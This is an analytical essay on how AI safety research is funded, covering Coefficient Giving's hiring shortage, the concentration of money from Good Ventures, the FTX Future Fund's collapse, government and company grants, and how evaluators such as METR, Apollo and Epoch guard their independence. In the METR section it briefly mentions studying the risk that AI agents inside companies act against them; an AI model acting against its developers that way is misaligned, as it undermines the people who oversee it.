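Coefficient's technical team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, but most of these people want to do research. Mendel says those who know the field well are usually settled in their jobs, and some strong researchers turn out to lack other qualities a grantmaker needs. When Coefficient offered him his job, he was the last candidate left. In late 2025 he hoped to hire three or four people but wasn't confident of finding them.

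Pay may be part of the problem. Advertised starting salaries ranged from about $126,000 to $287,000, with more for exceptional candidates. These are good salaries for a nonprofit, but far below what some safety researchers can earn at AI companies. Hiring was also slow. Applications closed on 24 November, candidates had until January to complete a paid test of six to eight hours, and the team hoped to make offers in February.

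There is no well-developed way to train for grantmaking, and funders are cautious about whom they trust with millions of dollars. Hazell compared grantmaking with research, where someone can review a new employee's work before it is released. A busy manager may find it harder to check whether a junior grantmaker has judged an applicant well. Hazell also admitted that Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

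In spring 2026 Coefficient tried to fill more than ten posts across five teams. The technical team wasn't one of them, though some of the new staff would work on closely related projects. Coefficient extended the deadline by a week because it had too few applications. In June, a pseudonymous commenter posted what they said was a rejection email from the same round, which gave the number of applications as over 1,500. Nobody has confirmed that the email is genuine, but if it is, there were up to 150 applicants for each post.

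Several readers were wrong to infer from the 1,500 applications that the shortage was imaginary, because very few of the applicants may be able to do the job. But the applications do show that Coefficient is short of people it considers good enough, and that shortage depends on where it sets its standard. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned to. It sometimes makes an offer to the runner-up, but not to anyone below its standard, partly because managers have little time to spare.

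One reader, Robi Rahman, answered that Coefficient should then hire more managers. Salaries are a small expense, since paying someone $170,000 to give out $30 million in grants costs less than 1% of that money. The larger risk is that a weak grantmaker funds something harmful, or takes up so much of a senior colleague's time that the team gets less done. Mendel expected to lower the hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage. He acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

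### How senior a candidate must be

Scott Alexander asked Hazell why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell answered that the shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who could manage others and build teams. Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers needed that much experience. If so, he wrote, Coefficient should say so in its advertisements, because otherwise thousands of people would put effort into applications that had no chance. For this reason, he had stopped urging his friends to apply.

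Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell's answer as Alexander reported it. Some jobs need years of experience, such as specialist roles in China or information security, but he said that general grantmaking often suits people straight out of university. He named four people his team had hired at that stage, including Hazell, who had all moved a lot of money within 18 months. But a team can hire only so many of them before it needs another experienced manager. Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior. He said that senior people were harder to find, and that many bright applicants lacked other qualities the job required.

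The technical team's advertisement supports Muehlhauser. For its most junior post, the team asked for roughly six months to two years of relevant experience, which could include a research master's degree or a mentorship programme. Ewart's background was an undergraduate degree and a fellowship at Anthropic. But in September another reader, Jenna Parr, pointed out that Muehlhauser's four examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. So some new graduates can get these jobs, though typical ones probably cannot.

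Some of the more experienced recruits come from the organisations that grants are supposed to support. Robertson founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a charity that grew from two employees to more than 20 during her time there. Rohan Subramani, who joined another Coefficient team in May, had founded and led Aether, a small research group. Ben Goldhaber had helped start new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation. They may do more good as grantmakers, but if a small group loses its leader, that loss offsets some of the benefit of the $30 million a new hire might move.

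Training more people would avoid some of this. MATS now offers a fellowship in which junior grantmakers investigate grants alongside Coefficient's technical staff. Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested letting many more people start with very small grants or part-time work, and giving larger budgets to those who did well. This would also give Coefficient better evidence than a test of a few hours.

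### How much investigation a grant needs

The number of grantmakers a funder needs depends on how carefully it investigates grants. Buhl thought Coefficient was so short of grantmakers because its staff spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views about each grant, and asked why it didn't relax this practice instead of hiring. Hazell replied in June that funders in the field were already investigating less rigorously than a year before.

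By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and simplified approval, and its giving had risen sharply. The spring recruits probably contributed little to the increase. Applications closed on 24 May, and if hiring took as long as the technical team had planned for its previous round, offers went out around the end of August. Most of the increase must have come from existing staff making larger grants more quickly. Coefficient could give away much more without many more people, which makes it less likely that a missing hire leaves $30 million unspent for a year.

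Coefficient still says that staff time is its main constraint, and for some kinds of grant this is plausible. A grantmaker can safely spend less time on a group whose work she has followed for years than on one she has never heard of. Faster decisions may therefore help established grantees more than unfamiliar small groups, unless grantmakers use the time they save to look at new applicants.

Funders could also divide the work differently. *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a post from July 2026, proposes that they hire full-time strategists and publish detailed plans for the projects they want. People would apply to carry out a plan the funder had already assessed, so the grantmaker would mainly have to judge the applicants. Another option is to pay outside specialists to review proposals part-time, as many research funders do, though in AI safety it may be hard to find experts who have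 no stake in the result.

Part-time grantmaking might attract people who would never apply for the full-time job. After Mendel's post, one critic of Coefficient's technical judgement sent the organisation a list of about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to give up their research or other work, but would have been interested in regranting.

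## The view that too few funders decide independently

Hiring more grantmakers doesn't help a group if the grantmakers' main donor won't support its kind of work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, saw this when he helped assess applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), he estimated that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Coefficient Giving's advice. Even groups that Good Ventures was willing to support often got 80% of their money from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". Groups in the areas it avoided had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field.

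The quarter was a guess, and the 80% seems to have been an impression. But Todd had seen the effect on a funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5–15 million but gave over $19 million because it found so many good opportunities. Even so, he estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did.

### How much of the money comes from one funder

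The funders in the first section's table gave about $490 million in 2025, and Coefficient gave 72% of that. The 2026 total below also includes Lightcone Commons and BlueDot, and uses the latest figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

| Year and assumption | Coefficient | All listed funders | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $351M | About $490M | 72% |
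| 2026, with every plan and estimate | $1,000M | About $1,880M | 53% |
| 2026, if Longview's giving doesn't grow and the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | $1,000M | About $1,330M | 75% |

Coefficient's projected share falls in 2026 only because of two weak estimates from Manifund, $350 million for Longview and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. If both are far too high, the field will be slightly more concentrated than it was in 2025.

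Double counting understates Coefficient's share because it inflates the total but not Coefficient's column. If $25 million of the 2025 total is a duplicate, the true share is 75%. The correction for 2026 is probably no more than two percentage points, since the overlapping funds are small compared with Coefficient.

A bigger problem is that the table leaves out some donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI. The low end of that range is about equal to the table's total for 2025, even though Coefficient's own giving more than doubled between the two years. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, Coefficient's share was 47%, or 53% using the unofficial count of $400 million, which includes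 governance grants. Todd's "over half" is therefore still fair, and the real share could be as high as three-quarters.

These are shares of the money Coefficient directs, which includes money from other donors it advises, whereas Todd counted only money from Good Ventures. In a late 2024 discussion under *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Coefficient influenced at 95% or more. Luke Muehlhauser replied that this was wrong, particularly for his own governance team. Coefficient's totals for 2025 suggest the share was about 80% across all causes, but it doesn't publish the split for AI. A group that gains a second donor who follows Coefficient's advice depends less on Good Ventures' money, but still depends on Coefficient's judgment.

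### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area (*An update from Good Ventures*). It told the affected grantees but didn't publish a list, so other donors had to work out where the gaps were. Todd compiled a list for AI safety and related work. The table below compares it with an update Coefficient posted on 1 October 2025.

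| Work that lost funding | Todd's examples | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures will consider more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case |
| Problems that remain even if AI systems behave as intended | Whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally; regulation of explosive economic growth | Open to the first of these |
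| The "rationality community", a circle concerned with clear reasoning and the risks of AI | LessWrong, Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No change announced |
| Outreach to secondary-school pupils | Non-Trivial | No change announced |

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures had not abandoned but was funding only partly or not at all. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient had judged most work in agent foundations, a branch of mathematical research, to be below its funding bar. Todd thought Coefficient was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. He therefore saw the shortage of grantmakers as the problem for ordinary technical research. FAR.AI has since received its large grant.

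Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In the forum discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for and couldn't know every grantee. He said each unusual area took time, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He would rather "leave potential value on the table" than keep defending work he had doubts about.

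Many readers took this to mean that Moskovitz was worried about bad publicity. He objected that publicity was only part of it, though he did think research on AI consciousness might make people associate AI safety with science fiction. Habryka thought Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain methods and associations, since Lightcone worked on AI safety and still couldn't get a grant. Moskovitz replied that he had tried to make finer distinctions between grantees and failed, so he had to use "broad strokes".

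### How one refusal spreads

A group that depends on one funder has little time to recover if that funder leaves. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, gets 80% of it from one funder and has $1 million in the bank. If that funder leaves and the group doesn't cut its spending, it runs out of money in seven and a half months. If five funders each covered a fifth of its spending and one left, the same $1 million would last two and a half years.

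Some groups found other donors after Good Ventures left. A member of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described its losses in a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to support Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026. Rethink Priorities had also raised some money for research on whether AI systems could be sentient, but nobody had made a long-term commitment to that work. A funder can reduce the damage by giving plenty of notice or a final grant, though the group still has to find a new funder.

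Finding a new funder is harder if other funders treat the first refusal as a bad sign, as they often have good reason to. For example, if half of a large funder's 100 applicants are good, and it refuses 30% of the good ones and 80% of the others, it refuses 15 good groups and 40 weak ones, so only 27% of the groups it refuses are good. A second funder who knew nothing else about a refused applicant should therefore be more sceptical of it. But if the first funder has left the whole area, it refuses everybody, so its refusals are not evidence about quality, and half of the applicants it refuses are good.

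Outsiders often can't tell why Coefficient refused a group. According to Habryka, Coefficient's staff told him until late 2023 that it would be very unusual to reject a grant most of them thought clearly better than average. He said this stopped being true once Good Ventures took a closer interest. Muehlhauser said refusals had never shown what most of the staff thought, because staff often disagreed and didn't vote on grants. On either account, other donors shouldn't read too much into a refusal. One commenter knew a few people who had treated Coefficient's priorities as close to proof of what was worth funding, but nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

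A dominant funder's legal limits also affect the rest of the field. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't give to political campaigns. Personal donors can, but few have as much to give. This matters far more to a group that wants to change the law than to one that publishes technical research.

It is less clear whether regranting overcomes reputational limits. Moskovitz once suggested giving money to a separate organisation that would choose its own grants, but his staff told him critics would still hold him responsible. This had already happened in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin, and Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for Boudin himself. A donor with this experience has less reason to use regranting for work he would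 hesitate to fund directly.

Some groups may avoid controversial work without ever asking a funder to support it. Habryka told Moskovitz that his decisions had made people more cautious about what they said and worked on. Moskovitz accepted this, said he hadn't intended it and offered to try to reduce it. This effect is hard to observe because funders have no record of proposals that nobody wrote.

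Habryka also blamed Coefficient for discouraging alternatives to itself. He had started Lightspeed Grants so that donors other than Jaan Tallinn could distribute money through a shared process, and he asked Coefficient to pay for development and running costs. He said that after six months of delay, Coefficient told him it wasn't interested in funding any of Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong. He stopped work on Lightspeed largely for that reason. Another commenter answered that it was more natural for Tallinn to pay for such a project, since a grant programme funded by Coefficient wouldn't be very independent of it. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. Two years later he was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which has much the same purpose as Lightspeed.

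### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, AI safety had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund. It opened that February, and most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its first four months, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. By comparison, Coefficient's technical team gave less than $50 million in all of 2024. The fund's main experiments were an open call for applications and a large regranting programme, according to its first public update.

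The FTX Future Fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

It is unclear how much the fund left unpaid. Longterm Wiki puts the promised grants that were never paid at about $160 million. If that's right, the fund either made many more promises after June or had paid very little of the original $132 million. The figure may also be the fund's total commitments, mistakenly reported as unpaid grants. The blog post *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* puts FTX's total philanthropic giving from 2021 onwards at $190 million, including $5 million to Ought, an AI research nonprofit,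 and $15 million to Longview. The loss of Longview's grant could also have affected groups that never applied to FTX, since Longview is itself a funder.

Recipients also had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover past gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. Its British charity returned about $4.2 million, according to a regulator's report quoted in *Habryka's Quick takes*. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that in 2023 FTX's new managers were considering whether they could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit.

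The risk of having to repay a grant can shorten a nonprofit's runway. A group with $1 million in the bank and costs of $100,000 a month appears to have ten months of runway. If $600,000 of that came from FTX and the group might have to give it back, it can safely count on only four. People had also left secure jobs to start AI safety projects while FTX money was available. When it stopped, they applied to the remaining funders, which made grants harder to get even for groups that had never dealt with FTX.

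Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". Another commenter thought people had been wrong to treat two large funders as enough. Having FTX as a second funder also didn't reduce the criticism Moskovitz received, because outsiders associated him with Bankman-Fried's views.

Good Ventures is unlikely to fail in the same way, because Tuna and Moskovitz can't take back the billions they have already put into it. Its grantees have more reason to worry that it will change its mind, as it did in 2024, though it was able to apologise and warn them then.

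### How much more outside money might achieve

Coefficient agrees that the field needs more funders. In their October 2025 essay, Berger and Givens wrote that opportunities they recommended to outside donors were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant for AI safety. The marginal grant is the one Good Ventures would drop first if it had slightly less money, so the comparison is not with its average grant.

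Coefficient stated the range as its belief and didn't publish a calculation, but it gave four reasons. Some excellent projects fall outside what Good Ventures will support. Policy groups in particular benefit from donors who suit their political or national setting. Other funders can notice what Coefficient misses. Berger and Givens also thought the whole field was underfunded, so even familiar projects could use more money.

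Limits that grantees set for themselves may explain part of the multiple. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their money, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant produces one unit of good per dollar and the grantee produces 1.5. The outside dollar and the matching dollar together produce three units, but Good Ventures' dollar would have produced one unit elsewhere, so the outside donor has added two. If the grantee produces three units per dollar, the donor adds five. These results match Coefficient's range, but it doesn't say that it reasoned this way, and some of its recommendations involve no matching.

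The estimate comes from Coefficient, which was looking for donors. Its essay invited people giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, and the organisation was already advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. The estimate also describes projects that Coefficient chose to recommend, which are presumably better than most that Good Ventures turns down. Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 comes from a different funder's round and supports the same general conclusion, but it is also a personal judgement.

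Both estimates also predate the rise in giving in 2026, so the same multiple may no longer hold. If Good Ventures has lowered its bar to spend more, its marginal grant is worth less and outside projects look better by comparison. But new donors have probably taken some of the best opportunities, and Good Ventures announced the day before the essay appeared that it would reconsider some of the excluded areas.

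Coefficient did give one example of a mistake that another funder had partly made up for. It had been slow to act on its view that AI advances were making technical safety research more valuable. The Tactical Opportunities Fund was paying for some of that research before Coefficient expanded its own programme in 2025.

### Whether more funders would decide differently

A dominant funder may be right to turn projects down. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that his team had looked for right-of-centre policy projects for years and found only a few that met its standard. He said Coefficient could find "millions (maybe tens of millions)" for such work from Good Ventures or other donors. Habryka thought the team hadn't met most of the people who could do it well, partly because of Coefficient's own earlier choices. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, because discouraged founders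 don't apply, which also leaves a funder with few good applications.

Muehlhauser's answer is more persuasive for projects that Coefficient has examined than for the areas Good Ventures left, because Good Ventures said it was probably giving up significant opportunities there.

More funders would give a good project more chances, but only if they judged it separately. Suppose each funder wrongly refuses 30% of good projects. With one funder, 30 out of 100 good projects get nothing. With three funders who decide independently, fewer than 3 get nothing. If all three follow the same adviser, 30 still get nothing.

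The same calculation applies to harmful projects. If each funder would mistakenly accept 10% of them, one funder would support 10 out of 100, while three funders deciding independently would support about 27 between them. A commenter on Good Ventures' decision raised this worry, and thought FTX had quickly funded bad projects that damaged everyone's reputation. The risk is modest for most technical research, where a failed project mainly wastes money. It is more serious for political campaigns, or for research that could make AI systems more dangerous.

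Many existing funders are closely connected. Coefficient has paid for part of Longview's work, and it sends some donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Grantmakers move between organisations, as Julian Hazell did when he left Coefficient for Astralis. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by the news site Transformer, warned of "group think" among funders and the nonprofits they support, and doubted that new donors would correct Coefficient's mistakes if they deferred to it. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

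Even so, funders with similar beliefs don't always make the same choices. In the round Todd took part in, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.1 million for the Center for AI Safety, which Coefficient wasn't funding. It also gave $250,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Todd thought other donors should consider giving Apollo more. Tallinn's money and a separate panel of assessors helped these groups, although the panel included people from the same community as Coefficient's staff.

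Todd suggested that smaller donors look for new groups that need less than $250,000, which Coefficient can easily miss, and refer the successful ones to Coefficient once they are ready to grow. This could help more groups survive their first year, but those that then grew on Coefficient's money would depend on it as much as the groups Todd was worried about.

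## The view that research needs income beyond philanthropy

More donors would make a research group's funding more secure, but the group would still depend on donations. It would have to win grant renewals every one to three years, and donors can withdraw funding for reasons unrelated to the research, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

Gifts also don't grow with demand for a group's work. If twice as many AI companies want a nonprofit to test their models for free, it has to raise twice as much money, whereas a business that charges for tests earns twice as much. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) gave a similar reason for its decision to become a company, saying that demand was growing quickly and that it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. FAR.AI remains a nonprofit but argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that having several kinds of funder helps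 it offer long-term jobs and survive changes in available funding.

Besides philanthropy, a group can seek income from governments, AI companies or paying clients. Governments and companies have so far provided much less than philanthropists. The UK-led Alignment Project has £27 million, about 3.5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, and the AI companies' joint fund has had little more than $10 million since 2023. But a group of five people needs only a small part of either fund, so the terms of a grant matter more to it than the fund's size.

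### Government grants

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. Universities, registered nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. In March 2025 the institute had also opened a smaller Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits, described on its *Grants* page. Canada pays for AI safety research through CIFAR, a research organisation. The Canadian sums in the table are presumably in Canadian dollars.

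| Programme | Grant per project | Length | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £50,000 to £1M | 6–24 months, or 4–6 if the institute pays directly | 60 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Catalyst Grants (Canada) | $100,000 | 1 year | 10 |
| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | $165,000 | 1 year, perhaps a second | 4 |
| Solution Networks (Canada) | $700,000 | No figure | 2 |

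The Alignment Project's first form gave applicants up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for what they would produce and 200 for the budget. The institute planned to choose a shortlist within a week of the September deadline. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from one of the institute's researchers, who took no part in the final decision. The institute planned to answer between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. The Challenge Fund's timetable also adds up to eight to ten weeks.

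More than 800 people or teams applied for grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the overall success rate was about 7.5%, but more than half of those who wrote a full proposal got a grant. Most unsuccessful applicants therefore lost only the time it took to write a few pages. The public announcement came in February 2026, three months after decisions were due. Applicants may have heard earlier, but some may have waited longer than planned.

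If the institute awarded the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. That would pay for one researcher for about a year and a half, at the full cost of $400,000 a year used earlier. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to develop an AI system that is safe by design. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead the other two projects that the institute described in detail.

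The Alignment Project's payment terms suit a university, which can easily cover costs up front, better than a small nonprofit. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. It will consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases. Suppose a nonprofit wins £600,000 for a year's work and spends £50,000 a month. If the institute pays for each month 30 days after it ends, the nonprofit has to spend £100,000 of its own before the first payment arrives, which a group with one month's runway can't do.

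The grant pays for one project, including salaries, computing, travel and a share of the rent and administration. It doesn't pay for lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project. The group usually reports through a monthly call with its assigned researcher, agreed financial and other measures, and a final report. If the group can't finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The group owns what it invents but must let the Alignment Project use it free of charge.

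The lead applicant also needs an employment contract with the organisation that receives the grant throughout the grant period. A group without charitable status would probably have to apply through its fiscal sponsor. The institute said it could often find a host for independent researchers.

In Britain, a nonprofit that starts charging for evaluations could find it harder to get government grants. Under subsidy law, an "enterprise" that has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years can't apply for more of them. The limit generally doesn't apply to charities, but it may apply to one that offers goods or services on a market.

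The Alignment Project has also been no more predictable than a private donor. In February 2026, ministers promised a second round that summer in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run more academic grant programmes. It didn't give a reason, but the departures from its alignment team to Resolution may have made another round difficult to run. A group that had budgeted around the summer round would have had to look for the money elsewhere.

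Canada's programme is even less suitable for most independent groups. The $27 million programme would begin with current and emerging risks, not the possibility that very capable AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). University researchers lead both Solution Networks, one on bias against dialects and the other on AI-generated material in courts (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). Each Catalyst Grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Justine Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The four projects that CIFAR (2026) funded as part of the Alignment Project are closer to the work of groups like FAR.AI, but $165,000 would pay for less than half a researcher at the costs assumed above.

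Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was still offering money for related work in October 2026, when its *Funded projects* page listed open funding under two programmes, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust. A small nonprofit whose research fits one of these calls should apply, but it would be unwise to hire permanent staff on the assumption that another government grant will follow the first.

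### Money and computing from AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Jaan Tallinn and several foundations also contributed. The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, 11 recipients shared just over $5 million, about $460,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio, as well as universities and businesses.

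About one in ten proposals succeeded, a slightly better rate than in the Alignment Project, but applicants waited much longer. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants in December 2025. In between, the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The calls covered biological risks, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so a group with a different research agenda had little chance. In August 2026 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

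Companies also give through the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects. This arrangement protects researchers better than a direct grant would, because OpenAI doesn't decide who gets the money. But OpenAI can still decide whether to contribute again, so a fund that wants more money from OpenAI has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass it.

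Some help comes as computing credits. The Alignment Project had up to £5 million in cloud credits to give away when it launched, according to DIGIT. Credits are nearly as good as cash to a group that would otherwise buy the same computing, but the group can't use them to pay staff. If a group spends $1 million of its $4 million budget on computing, free credits could cover at most a quarter of its costs.

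Evaluators also need access to unreleased models and information about how they were trained, which they can't get outside the AI companies. The companies can attach conditions to this access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected the tests to affect whether the companies released the models. The post describes the tests as informal pilots and cautions against treating them as audits.

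### From nonprofit to company

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor and was still asking for donations at the end of 2024, in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its owners but is legally committed to a public purpose. It had told its philanthropic funders that this might happen and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

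Apollo thinks AI safety will become a large market and wants to help shape it. Its first product monitors AI agents that write software. To pay for the product team, it sold shares to investors led by 50Y, including the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to accept.

Donors had paid for the nonprofit's research, so the new company couldn't take it without paying. Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission, such as by supporting research on evaluating AI systems. This gives the donors some protection, though outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair without seeing the valuation.

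Apollo also reserved a seat on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. The other two directors on the three-seat board can outvote him unless Apollo has given him further powers. If the board grows to six, it will add a second mission director, but the two would still be a minority.

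Luthien, another AI safety group becoming a public benefit corporation, has created a similar seat but hasn't set a date for filling it. For now it relies on its founders, whose shares carry seven times the normal votes. This protects the mission through the early rounds of investment, as long as the founders remain committed to it.

The results so far are encouraging but incomplete. By May 2026 Apollo Research had opened an office in San Francisco and was hiring researchers as well as product staff. In November, Apollo published details of a four-month pilot in which six evaluators work with OpenAI. The pilot covers training and internal use as well as tests of finished models, and Apollo has promised public reports. But it gave no revenue figures in these announcements, so it is unclear how much of its growth comes from customers and how much from investors.

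A company that lives on investment rather than income has a limited runway, just as a nonprofit does, and can stop fundraising only when revenue from customers covers its costs. Even as a company, Apollo expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research.

### METR, Epoch AI and independence

An evaluator that depends on AI companies for money has a reason to please them. The risk of bias is greatest when the evaluator judges whether a company's system is safe, because the company may want a particular answer and the public often can't check the work.

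METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would consider gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The current rule excludes potential donors who know METR's work unusually well, some of whom are rich.

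The policy also makes it harder to hire. To assess a company's safety arguments, METR needs people who could work at that company, so it has to compete with the rapidly rising pay there. Barnes said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree. Donors also pay for tests that benefit the companies, which could easily afford them.

In return, METR can publish a favourable assessment without anyone suspecting that the company bought it. This helped with its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. METR says in *Why donate?* that support from many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy.

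But METR is not fully independent of the companies. It uses large amounts of free access to their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew this access, METR would have to pay for whatever it could buy and might lose the rest, though it would lose less than a group that relies on the same company for salaries. METR discloses the arrangement and promises to report any conflict of interest it can't remove.

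Epoch AI accepts AI companies as clients and, according to its *Funders* page, has done paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, with OpenAI, and the two have since worked together on an audit of the data. Epoch AI also evaluates other companies' models. A rival could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath gives it any advantage when the companies' models are compared on the test.

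Epoch tries to manage this through rules about its work. It wants full control over what it publishes, prefers projects whose results will be public, and promises to disclose sponsorship and any agreements that give companies access to data. It may make exceptions, for example when a government asks for advice on a sensitive subject. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend when its work mattered most, but the shares give it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

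Such rules are easier to defend for Epoch than they would be for METR. If Epoch overstates a model's mathematical ability, readers may misjudge how fast AI is advancing, whereas a company may go on using dangerous models if METR wrongly concludes that it can control them. Epoch's projects do sometimes affect important decisions, so the difference is one of degree.

Accepting clients has also not made Epoch independent of its main donor, Coefficient. Epoch lists about $50 million in grants and donations since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient. The list leaves out most gifts below $70,000 and gives no figure for Schmidt Sciences, so the true share is slightly lower. Epoch doesn't publish its income from clients, but says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. METR's list of more than a dozen institutional and individual supporters doesn't include Coefficient. A group as well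 known as METR, at least, can therefore refuse AI companies' money without relying on Coefficient.

Apollo Research takes a third approach, described in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks companies to pay the market price for evaluations and won't accept a fee that depends on the result. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so that they can't reward it outside the contract.

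These rules deal with the most obvious ways to buy a result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. If OpenAI accounts for half of an evaluator's sales, the evaluator risks losing that income by publishing something OpenAI dislikes, even if the fee for the current job is fixed. Having many clients would help, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. An evaluator could also ask for a long contract that bars the company from cancelling over an unfavourable finding.

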